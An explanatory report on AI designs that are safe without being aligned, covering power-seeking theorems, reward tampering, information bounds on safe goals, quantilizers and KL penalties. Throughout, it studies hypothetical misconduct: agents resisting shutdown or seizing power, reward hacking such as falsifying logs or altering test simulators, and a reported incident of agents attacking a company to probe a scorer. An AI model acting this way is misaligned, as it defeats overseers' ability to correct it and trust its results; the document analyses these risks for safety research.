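# AI Systems That Are Safe Without Being Aligned: Theory of Restrained and Non-Consequentialist Agents

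## What safety without alignment means

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) distinguish alignment from safety. A system is aligned if its motivations are the ones its designers intended, and safe if its behavior does not cause a catastrophe, whatever its motivations. Most technical work aims at alignment, in the hope that aligned systems will also be safe. In a smaller, mostly theoretical literature, researchers accept that a system may end up with the wrong goals and look for designs that limit how hard, how far ahead or by what means it pursues them.

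This report takes its definition of alignment from Steven Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), part of a series on AI that works on the same principles as the human brain. Byrnes defines the problem as building an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as broadly capable as a person) that has the motivations its programmers want it to have. He takes no stand on what those motivations should be. An AGI that cares only about designing a better solar cell is aligned if that is what its programmers wanted, even though it doesn't share anyone's values more broadly.

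Safety here concerns only what happens, and specifically accidents. If a tyrant orders an obedient AI to kill people and it does, the system still counts as safe, much as "nuclear weapons safety" does not cover a launch that a president orders. This usage sounds odd, but it separates the engineering question of whether the machine will do something disastrous that its makers did not want from the political question of who gets to use it.

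An AI system can be aligned without being safe, or safe without being aligned. Suppose an energy company asks an AGI to design a fusion power plant. If the system is trying to produce what the company has in mind, and the plant runs without disaster, the system is both aligned and safe.

An AI can be aligned without being safe. Byrnes cites the case of an AI that sincerely does what its designers want and produces a fusion design. The design also makes nuclear weapons much easier to build, which nobody thought to ask about, and a catastrophe follows. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) adds that an aligned AI might build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one.

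Suppose instead that training gave the system the goal of getting high ratings from its reviewers, and no goal involving power plants. Such a system is not aligned. If it is capable enough, it is also unsafe, because it might take over the computers that record the ratings and stop anyone from switching it off.

For the last combination, leave that unwanted motive in place, but build the system so that it gives no weight to anything after today's review session. It will flatter the reviewers and perhaps hide the weak spots in its drawings. A takeover that needs weeks to pay off holds no attraction for it. Nobody would call this system aligned, yet it may well be safe, unless the flattery gets a dangerous plant approved. (The short horizon blocks one route to catastrophe and leaves that one open.)

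The designers presumably intended the short horizon, so under Byrnes's permissive definition the system does have one of the motivations they wanted. Researchers usually judge alignment by the system's goal and treat the limit on its horizon separately. They disagree about whether designers can install that limit without solving much of the alignment problem in the process. Byrnes, who calls alignment "the lion's share" of technical safety, thinks that safety without it is close to unattainable.

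### The dispute over the words

"Safety" and "alignment" have no settled meaning in the literature. David Krueger, a founding research director at the UK's AI Security Institute, writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that "AI safety" caught on around 2015. He thinks people worried about human extinction adopted the phrase to gain legitimacy, because it was broad enough to include preventing self-driving car crashes. The label then became too broad for their purposes, and many of them switched to "AI alignment", which Krueger's 2021 doctoral thesis already described as the more popular term. He now sees "AI safety" coming back as shorthand for the original worry. A researcher recently told him that they did alignment and none of "that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

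The meaning of "alignment" also changed, and Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* traces the change to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate a word if the user wrote the request as an unfinished list of translations, but it did not follow plain instructions. Developers had to teach it to act as though it wanted to follow them, and they called the techniques for doing this "alignment." The word had meant getting a system to *want* to do what people want, but it came to mean getting a system to *do* what people want. These differ because a system that wants to do what people want can still fail through ignorance. On Christiano's definition, an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants, so an assistant that buys someone apples, not knowing they prefer oranges, is still aligned.

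Some current definitions of alignment leave out motives almost entirely. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak holds that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance" and not about loving humanity. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), on the same blog, says that newer models are better aligned on measures that include compliance with a written specification, but that the improvement falls short of what the rising stakes require. Compliance of this kind concerns behavior, so a system could comply very well even if its motives were quite different from the intended ones.

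Others would divide the term "alignment" or broaden it. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* separates "aimability" (the system does what its owner intends, good or bad) from "goalcraft" (choosing goals that lead to good outcomes). In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved in some cases where the AI systems are not aligned in the usual sense. He calls his definition "somewhat deviant".

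"Safety" also has no agreed meaning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on what makes a piece of research AI safety research. They argue for the broadest definition, which covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. The theory of restrained agents uses a much narrower sense, in which only catastrophe counts. Even in this sense, the acceptable level of risk varies. Some researchers, following Eliezer Yudkowsky, use a much looser standard than ordinary products have to meet, and call an AGI safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

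Moral alignment is another distinct property. A system is morally aligned if plausibly moral rules guide most of its behavior and it can apply them to nearly any action open to it. A chatbot that lies to its users and abuses them is not morally aligned, but it is safe if only a few resilient researchers can use it. Conversely, a system might follow a respectable moral theory that tells it to sacrifice a great many people for a larger good, and even a morality of strict duties is not guaranteed to rule out catastrophic actions. When safety and moral alignment conflict, there is a good case for putting safety first. People can usually relax a safety measure later, but nobody can reverse an extinction, and nobody can be sure that the system has the right moral theory or applies it correctly.

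A few writers suspect that alignment works against safety. Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that progress on alignment does net harm because it makes AI easier for malicious people to control. Kirk-Giannini's *Is Alignment Unsafe?* gives reasons to doubt this conclusion. The accident-only definition of safety excludes Yum's worry, which is about deliberate misuse, but that doesn't make the worry less serious.

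The case for seeking safety without alignment draws on what Krueger calls the assurance problem, the difficulty of telling whether a system is aligned. Developers shape these systems by trial and error, which he compares to training a dog with treats, and they have no good way to inspect what the system ended up wanting. The training objective does not show this either. Christiano points out that evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans are motivated to maximize it. If a restraint worked regardless of the system's motives, those motives would matter less, though someone would still have to verify the restraint.

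### Is safety too cheap?

An obvious complaint is that safety alone is easy to achieve. A computer that is switched off is safe, and so is an AGI in a sealed box on the seabed whose output nobody reads. Critics of the word "safety" fear that it encourages researchers to build something harmless and useless, argue that it technically counts as an AGI, and declare the problem solved. A related complaint is that a weak, harmless system does nothing to stop another developer from building a strong, dangerous one.

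The complaint is correct. A restrained design is interesting only if it stays safe at a level of ability where an unrestrained system would be dangerous, and is useful enough that somebody would choose to run it. Such designs may still be possible, because usefulness comes in degrees. A system that did an ordinary engineer's work very fast, without scheming, would be worth a lot even if a less inhibited system could do more. But we can't judge much from a safety guarantee until we know how much the restraint reduces the system's usefulness.

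### The basic concepts

The designs share a few technical terms. For example, suppose a bakery owner has an AI system order the ingredients each night.

The system's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each possible action, in each situation. For example, the policy determines what the system orders on a Thursday in December when ten kilos of flour are left. Its world model represents how its environment responds to its actions. The system can use this model to work out that ordering forty kilos of flour will leave some over on Monday, and perhaps also that sending the supplier a threatening email would bring the price down.

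A consequentialist agent chooses actions only by how it ranks the future outcomes they lead to. In the bakery, it would use the world model to predict the outcome of each possible action, then take the action whose outcome it ranks highest. It would object to the threatening email only because of bad results the email might have. Byrnes associates the term with preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or months ahead, and notes that humans also have other kinds of preferences. A baker who would refuse to cheat a supplier even if certain that no one would ever find out is not a pure consequentialist. An *unrestrained* consequentialist has no limit on how hard, how far ahead or by what means it pursues its outcomes.

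Reward is the score that designers give an agent to maximize. The owner wants a thriving bakery that she can be proud of, but she has no formula for that, so she uses the day's takings minus the recorded waste as the reward. This is a proxy reward, a score that only approximates what she wants. If the agent discovers that it can edit the waste log, it can score well by recording no waste, which is an example of reward hacking. Byrnes's examples of comparable behavior in real systems include a program trained to play Tetris that learned to survive forever by pausing the game.

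A base policy is a trusted source of ordinary behavior, and a restrained system may depart from it only by a limited amount. The natural choice here is a policy that imitates how the owner has placed orders over the past ten years. Although her orders were never optimal, none of them ruined the business or frightened a supplier.

"Only so far" needs a measure, and the usual one is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which gives in bits how far one probability distribution departs from another. Write π(a) for the probability that the agent takes action a in some situation, and β(a) for the probability under the base policy. Then

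D(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) · log₂( π(a) / β(a) ),

where the sum runs over all the actions that the agent might take. Say that on such Thursdays the owner orders 20 kilos half the time, 30 kilos a quarter of the time and 40 kilos a quarter of the time. An agent with the same habits has a divergence of zero. An agent that always orders 30 kilos has a divergence of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it always does something that the owner does on one evening in 1,024, the figure is 10 bits, and if there is any chance at all of its doing something that she would *never* do, the figure is infinite. So a cap on the divergence rules out some actions completely and limits how far the agent can favor the rest.

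The measure does not depend on the stakes, so rye flour and rat poison are assigned the same number of bits if they are equally rare in the owner's orders.

### Restraint and containment

Designers can limit a system from the outside or from the inside. Containment puts barriers around the agent without changing the agent itself: no internet connection, a person who approves every order, a second AI that checks the first one's output. The bakery's bank might cap the card at $500 a night. The cap wouldn't change an agent's preference for spending $5,000, and the agent would have every reason to look for a way around the cap. Containment also runs into the seabed problem, since a useful system has to get its output to somebody, and the system can affect the outside world through a person who acts on that output.

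Restraint changes the agent itself, so that it does not look for the dangerous plan or does not favor it. Christiano describes alignment as one approach to the wider problem of coping with an AI whose preferences may differ from its operator's, which he calls the "control problem", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Alignment removes that difference, and he explicitly excludes "a really secure box" from it. A restrained system's preferences may still differ from its operator's, as a boxed system's may, but it is not held back by a barrier that it might try to get past. A developer could sensibly use restraint and containment together, though the theory of restrained agents deals only with restraint.

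Some people want restraint for reasons other than preventing accidents. *De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint* recommends against giving AI agents expansive goals for which more is always better, partly because a well-aligned agent with such a goal could impose one narrow set of values on the whole future.

A restraint can sit in at least seven places, all of which have some counterpart in the bakery:

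- Optimization strength. The agent picks at random from the better orders that the owner might have placed, and does not hunt for the best order conceivable.
- Time horizon. It cares about tonight's order and gives no weight to next month.
- Confidence. If its world model leaves room for a bad result, it assumes the bad result and asks the owner.
- Side effects. It pays a penalty for disturbing things that have nothing to do with bread, such as the supplier's other contracts.
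- Having goals at all. It forecasts what each order would lead to, and the owner does the ordering.
- Preferences about shutdown. It will not pay anything, in money or in lost sales, to change the chance that the owner switches it off.
- Rules about its own acts. It does not lie to suppliers, even where one lie from it would prevent several lies by somebody else.

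## Why an agent that maximizes outcomes is thought dangerous

Each of these restraints limits an unrestrained consequentialist, an agent that will use any means to reach the outcome it ranks highest. The case for restraint depends on whether such an agent would be dangerous. Researchers have offered three main arguments that it would be, which concern power, the agent's own reward, and how much information it takes to describe a safe goal.

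### AIXI, the unrestrained ideal

The usual model of such an agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. At each step, AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward.

To predict what will happen, AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations and rewards. It discards the programs that get the history so far wrong and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. The weight it gives to a sequence x of observations and rewards, following a sequence a of actions, is

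ξ(x | a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the sum runs over all programs q that output x when given a. A program ten bits longer than a rival counts for about a thousandth as much. AIXI therefore favors simple explanations, but it never rules out a complicated one that fits.

AIXI plans ahead to a fixed final step. For each action it could take now, it calculates the total reward it can expect by that step, assuming it keeps learning and acting as well as possible. It takes the action with the highest expected total. If AIXI placed the bakery's orders, it would send the supplier the threatening email whenever doing so raised the expected total.

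AIXI treats whatever generates its reward as part of its environment, which it can learn about and perhaps act on. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* counts this in AIXI's favor, because AIXI pursues only an explicit reward signal and people are unlikely to mistake it for a friendly machine.

Critics object that AIXI stands outside the world it models, whereas a real system runs on hardware that it could damage or alter. A commenter on the essay adds that the theory assumes designers can give the agent any goal they like. The essay's author concedes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, produces a policy with no explicit planning. These objections don't make AIXI a bad model of an unrestrained consequentialist, but they do mean that a proof about AIXI doesn't automatically apply to the systems a company would build.

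### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals should tend to seek the same means, such as resources, information and their own survival. For example, an ordering system can't buy flour if it is switched off, whatever the flour is for. Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form in 2012. The early arguments for it were informal, and skeptics replied that its supporters were projecting human ambitions onto machines.

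Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to replace the intuitions with theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, which has finite sets of states and actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. A reward function assigns a number to every state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total discounted reward.

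Power, in this setting, is the ability to do well under many different reward functions. Turner and colleagues take the most that an agent could collect from a state s under each reward function and average the results. They subtract the reward for s itself, since the agent gets that whatever it does, and rescale:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the best achievable value, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions.

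Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such random number. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the agent is rewarded only for being in the dead end, the dead end has the most power. To get around this, Turner and colleagues count the ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. Suppose an agent must end up in one of four states and stay there. In one state it is off, and in the other three it is running in different ways. If it maximizes its long-run average reward, it will go to the state with the highest reward. Take any four different rewards and assign them to the states in every possible order.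 "Off" gets the highest reward in a quarter of the orderings, so in the other three quarters the optimal policy avoids shutdown.

Turner and colleagues prove a result of this kind for every environment with the right symmetries, including many in which the agent can shut down or break. For any reward function, at least half of its shuffled versions favor keeping options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises the figure to three quarters in a toy environment and shows that more symmetries can strengthen the tendency. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

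The theorems are correct, but they are about what holds for most shuffled versions of a reward function. Nobody builds an AI system by shuffling rewards at random, and most shuffled versions of a sensible goal are nonsense. The theorems also describe optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave the extension to policies that real systems learn for later work.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops some of these assumptions. His agent faces a finite decision tree and may value the final outcomes in any way. He still assumes that it maximizes expected utility, though he is skeptical of the standard arguments that a capable agent must do so. The agent's utilities come from a random process that is not biased toward any outcome, can produce any pattern of preferences, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything.

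Tarsney identifies power with the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. He proves that if one position offers every lottery that another offers, and others too, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the wider position. If the wider position extends the narrower one in every direction, so that the agent can always shift a little probability toward whatever it likes better, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and will even take some risk to reach it. He proves weaker versions for cases where one position is larger than another only after the outcomes are relabeled.

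In a slightly idealized picture, an agent that is off gets one lottery, the one that results from its doing nothing. An agent that is running can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and has other choices too. Free information likewise adds choices without removing any, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

Tarsney mainly doubts how much this lets anyone predict. Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and he proves that no ranking by power can cover all such cases and still predict what a random agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent veto an outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the other three at 1 expects 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent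 that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 expects 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. Which position gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants, and the theory was supposed to work without knowing that.

The doubt matters less if an agent could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position would serve its goals better, so most agents would find such power tempting, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as tempting. Tarsney contrasts this with a crowded world in which even the strongest actors can't hope for such control and trying to seize power is very risky. In that world, instrumental convergence might be of little use for predicting how agents will behave. So the argument from power is strongest for the first agent that is far more capable than everyone around it.

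Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power when it is unlikely to succeed and has a lot to lose by failing. He also does not defend the other claims that the argument for catastrophe depends on, such as that more power for an AI system means less power for people, or that designers will struggle to give it good goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that power could help an agent reach its goals without the agent pursuing it, and that an agent could pursue power without going so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that care far too little about human disempowerment, or that care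 so much about something else that it outweighs everything. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that such agents are likely.

As a criticism of claims about intelligent agents in general, this seems right to me in substance, and it fits Tarsney's results as well.

It has less force against an unrestrained consequentialist. Thorstad is reluctant to rob banks partly because some means are not open to him, and such an agent has no such limit. Its safety then depends entirely on whether its ranking of outcomes gives enough weight to people.

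Thorstad thinks capable systems may well give people enough weight, because language models already understand moral reasons. He told GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is some evidence that designers need not give a system its goal as a crude formula, but it is weak evidence about how a system would act, since a system can know what people would object to and do it anyway.

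### Interfering with reward

The argument from power applies to almost any final goal. In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made the narrower argument that a sufficiently advanced agent whose goal is reward itself would probably interfere with the process that provides its reward.

In the bakery, the agent receives its reward as a number in a file. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that its reward depends on how the bakery did and the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number the file contains. The two hypotheses make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the file, so no amount of ordinary experience can distinguish them.

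An agent that can think of both hypotheses has a reason to test them. It could raise one entry and see what reward it receives. If it receives the higher number, it has learned that its reward depends on the file, and that good bread is only one way to get a high number into it. Its best plan is then to take and keep control of the file. The owner might correct the entry or turn the system off, so the agent gains by preventing her from doing either. It also always has a reason to seek more security, because a little more makes future reward a little more certain.

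The argument holds only if the agent is good at forming hypotheses and planning experiments, and has no strong built-in bias toward the hypothesis its designers intended. The agent must also lose little by experimenting, interference must be physically possible, and the agent must be able to outmaneuver the people who would stop it. AIXI meets the conditions about reasoning almost by definition, since its list of programs includes both hypotheses.

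Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, gave the best-known reply. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* reports his argument that reward shapes a trained system's behavior but "reward is not the optimization target." During training, a high reward strengthens whatever tendencies led to it. A system that earned its rewards by ordering sensible amounts of flour might end up aiming to keep the shelves full, and not aiming to change the reward file.

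The reply shows that a system trained by reward need not be a reward maximizer, but it doesn't rule out that such a system will become one. The essay's author answers that developers will want systems that work for weeks and keep learning, with updates based on reward many times during a task. A competent system could then tell how well it was doing, and developers might even show it the rewards. If training rewards the same thing across a very wide range of tasks, a system that generalizes well may come to pursue reward much as AIXI does.

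But the author also describes ways this could fail. The system might prefer a stand-in for reward that matches it only until circumstances change, or it might stop caring about reward once it reflects on its own situation. A system that pursues an unintended stand-in could be just as dangerous as one that pursues reward. Turner's reply therefore weakens the prediction that agents will seize the reward channel in particular, but it does not weaken the argument from power.

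The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator. An incident like this can show that agents sometimes go after the scoring process at the expense of a third party, but not how common the behavior is, especially as many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. It also can't settle the disagreement between Turner and Cohen, because an agent that wants a high score would act the same way as one with a trained habit of passing tests by any means. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigations of such incidents to determine, among other things, whether training reinforced the behavior.

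### How many bits a safe goal needs

Neither argument would matter much if designers could write down a reward that was safe to maximize. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that writing such a reward for a capable enough agent would take an impractical amount of information.

The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer's true preferences are a reward function r* that scores only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about. The agent maximizes a proxy reward r̂. The designer chooses the proxy without knowing which environment the agent will face, while the agent knows the environment and picks the policy that earns the most proxy reward in it.

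Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading gets too high, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The outage count falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The designer could forbid this trick, but there are too many others to list.

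They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An agent that acts without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences will usually be useless and harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The best such policy earns what they call the contemporary value, V₀. For the grid, this is the value of leaving it under its present human management. An agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximizes an arbitrary reward does much worse, because it competently changes the world in ways the designer has no reason to want. The best expected result in this case is the primordial value, V̄, with a standard deviation of σ̄. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

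This definition is broad. If the threshold is close to V₀, an agent that leaves the grid moderately worse off than before counts as catastrophic. "Catastrophic" has its ordinary meaning only if the gap between the threshold and V₀ is enormous, as Marklund and colleagues suppose.

Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the information about r* that r̂ must contain if the agent's expected performance is to reach the threshold:

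I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

On the left is the mutual information, the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true preferences. The designer's message to the agent must be at least that long, if its length is fixed in advance. On the right, p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins:

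D(x ‖ y) = x · log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) · log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

Marklund and colleagues explain the bound with a special case. Suppose that one outcome in a hundred is safe, the rest are unsafe, and one in a million is attainable. This is like giving each outcome one of a million labels at random and then drawing a label, so that only outcomes with the drawn label are attainable. The agent sees the drawn label and picks the outcome with that label that scores highest on the proxy. The designer has to write the proxy before the draw, so the top-scoring outcome under each of the million labels needs a decent chance of being safe. Raising that chance from 1% to 50% takes D(0.5 ‖ 0.01), or about 2.33 bits, per label.

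The total is about 2.3 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photograph files. A choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need to make at least 2.3 million choices to convey the information this way. That is a lot of work, but a large company could do it. With these inputs, the bound doesn't support the claim that safe goals need a prohibitive amount of information.

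The inputs have to be far smaller before it does. With the threshold still at 0.5, the bound changes as follows:

| Baseline term, V̄ + σ̄/2 | Attainability, p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 10^(−100) | 1 in a million | 21 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 291 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 291 gigabytes |
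| 0.01 | 1 in a quadrillion | 291 terabytes |

The bound depends heavily on attainability but very little on the baseline term, which enters through a logarithm. The bound becomes forbidding somewhere around one in a quadrillion.

Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger total for the coding agent because they suppose that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that a sufficient contingency plan must cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the KL factor measures the information needed to pick out *a* safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to describe. For it to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about 2^(−16 trillion). The term could plausibly be that small if an outcome is a raw log of everything the agent observes, since nearly every possible log is gibberish, but a designer could rule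 out gibberish in a sentence.

Theorem 1 doesn't allow for that sentence, because it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning how the designer feels about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This assumption also makes tiny attainabilities far too easy to produce. Suppose the log records whether each of fifty households switches on a kettle at seven in the morning, and each does so with probability one half, whatever the agent does. No exact log then has an attainability above 2^(−50), and the bound comes to about 330 terabytes, since the designer would have to convey separate opinions even about mornings that differ by one kettle.

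Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and relax the assumption in Theorem 2. They divide the outcomes into cells, so that all outcomes in a cell have the same true reward and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. They argue that this need not help much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, where the agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them, a cell is no easier to attain than a single outcome.

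The kettles are a counterexample to that extreme case. All the mornings that differ only in their kettles can be grouped into one cell. If the environment is deterministic, only one pattern of kettles will occur, but the agent will land in the cell whichever pattern it is. If nothing else prevents it, the cell's attainability is therefore 1, and the bound drops from 330 terabytes to 2.3 bits, though this is only a lower bound, so 2.3 bits may not be enough. One cell that a capable agent can nearly always reach is enough to lower the bound this far. The bound stays prohibitive only if human preferences divide the possible futures into a vast number of unrelated kinds and nobody can predict which of them the agent will be able to reach.

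Whether human preferences are like that is an open question, and Marklund and colleagues leave fuller accounts of generalization to later work. Their theorems give precise conditions under which a capable maximizer is dangerous, but they provide no evidence that those conditions hold.

The theorems also cover only an agent that maximizes without limit and a proxy that is fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove separately that a sufficiently constrained agent can beat V₀ even with a proxy that carries very little information. They suggest an agent could also keep learning its designer's preferences as it works, by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. Developers often stop training early and freeze the system before deploying it, and such a system does not explicitly optimize any consequentialist objective while in use. Marklund and colleagues leave the conditions under which frozen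 systems are safe to future research.

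## Quantilizers and other limits on optimization strength

If maximizing a flawed proxy is dangerous, an obvious remedy is to have the agent try less hard. The oldest version is the satisficer, an agent that accepts any outcome that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon coined the term "satisficing" in the 1950s for how people make choices with limited time and information. The bakery owner might ask the system for an order that will bring in at least $900 tomorrow, and let it stop looking once it finds one.

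The threshold rules out poor plans but not extreme ones. A sensible flour order might bring in $950, and the threatening email to the supplier might bring in $2,000. Both meet the threshold, and a satisficer has no reason to prefer the flour order, so it adopts whichever plan it finds first.

Uncertainty makes this worse. Suppose the owner wants to be 99.9% sure of her $900. A sensible order could fall short on a rainy day, so perhaps a plan passes only if it gives the system a great deal of control over the shop and its customers. A satisficer could also meet its target by building a successor that maximizes.

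How safe it is to pick at random among the acceptable plans depends on the pool they come from. If the pool contains every conceivable plan, many of the ones that reach a demanding target will be plans no baker would consider. Extreme plans will be rare if the pool contains only what the owner might do, as in Jessica Taylor's quantilizer.

### The quantilizer

Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop, while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximizer that trades on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

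A quantilizer needs a base policy β, a proxy reward and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the possible actions by proxy reward and goes down the list until the actions it has collected have a total probability of q under the base policy. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. An action in this top group therefore has probability

π(a) = β(a)/q,

and every other action has probability zero. (An action that straddles the cutoff gets only part of its share.) With q = 1, the quantilizer simply imitates the base policy. As q shrinks, it comes closer to a maximizer that can choose only among things the base policy might do.

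Now let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is zero or more and which the designers need not know. Since π(a) is never larger than β(a)/q,

Σ π(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (β(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q)·Σ β(a)·c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most the base policy's expected harm divided by q. The proof doesn't use the proxy reward, so the bound holds however badly the designers chose it.

For example, suppose the owner is equally likely to carry out any of 1,000 plans. One of them would do $1 million of damage but gets the highest score because of a flaw in the proxy. A maximizer always picks it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so it picks the harmful one 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the owner. Expected damage is $1,000 for the owner, $10,000 for the quantilizer and $1 million for the maximizer.

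A 1% chance of disaster is still high. The bound on a quantilizer's risk is a multiple of the base policy's risk, so it is reassuring only if the base policy's risk is very low.

When designers know the base policy's expected harm but not which actions cause it, a quantilizer gets the most proxy reward of any rule that guarantees at most 1/q times that harm. If an agent takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does, all the harm might come from that action, and the agent would break the bound. The guarantee therefore requires capping how much the agent favors any action at 1/q. Under this cap, an agent gets the most proxy reward by raising the top-scoring actions to the cap and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does. The discussion of Taylor's proof in *When to use quantilization* credits V. Kosoy with observing that varying the cap produces every efficient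 trade-off between proxy reward and guaranteed harm.

A contributor to *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this optimality result the important part of Taylor's work, since developers of language models already keep their systems close to a base policy. The contributor recommends something like quantilization when a policy known to be safe is easy to specify but it is hard to say anything about harm except that it is never negative.

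The guarantee requires that harm is never negative, so it doesn't protect against the loss of benefits. Suppose that on one evening in twenty the owner orders extra bread for a shelter, a benefit the proxy doesn't record. Those orders score badly, so the quantilizer drops them. The designers could count every evening without a gift as a harm, but then the owner herself causes that harm on nineteen evenings in twenty, and a limit of ten times that rate guarantees nothing.

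Quantilizers are easy to approximate. The agent can draw N samples from the base policy and take the one with the highest proxy reward, a method known as best-of-N sampling. The chosen action is one of the N samples, so its harm can't exceed their combined harm, which on average is N times the base policy's. Ten samples therefore give the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

### KL penalties in language models

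Developers first train a language model to predict human text, which gives them a base policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then collect people's judgments of the model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and use its predictions as the proxy reward. They train the language model to maximize

E[r̂(a)] − τ · D(π ‖ β),

where r̂(a) is the proxy reward for answer a, D is the KL divergence from the base policy, and τ is the price of each bit of divergence. The policy that does this best is

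π(a) ∝ β(a) · 2^(r̂(a)/τ).

Each extra τ points of proxy reward doubles an answer's odds relative to its odds under the base policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), where this objective is still standard, gives the same result with natural logarithms in place of bits. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base policy as a prior belief about what the model should write, the reward as evidence, and the trained model as the updated belief.

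A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base policy is log₂(1/q) bits, or 3.32 bits for q = 0.1. However, a KL limit of 3.32 bits is a much weaker safeguard than a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The quantilizer caps how far it can favor *each* action, whereas KL divergence is an average, so an agent can use the entire limit to favor a single action. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, if the harmful plan scores far above all the others, an agent with a KL limit of 3.32 bits can pick it 43% of the time, compared with 1% for the quantilizer.

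### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues give a theoretical argument that weak optimization has at least some value. Their first theorem concerns how much information an unlimited maximizer needs in order to be safe, but they also prove that a limited agent can benefit from a proxy that carries almost no information.

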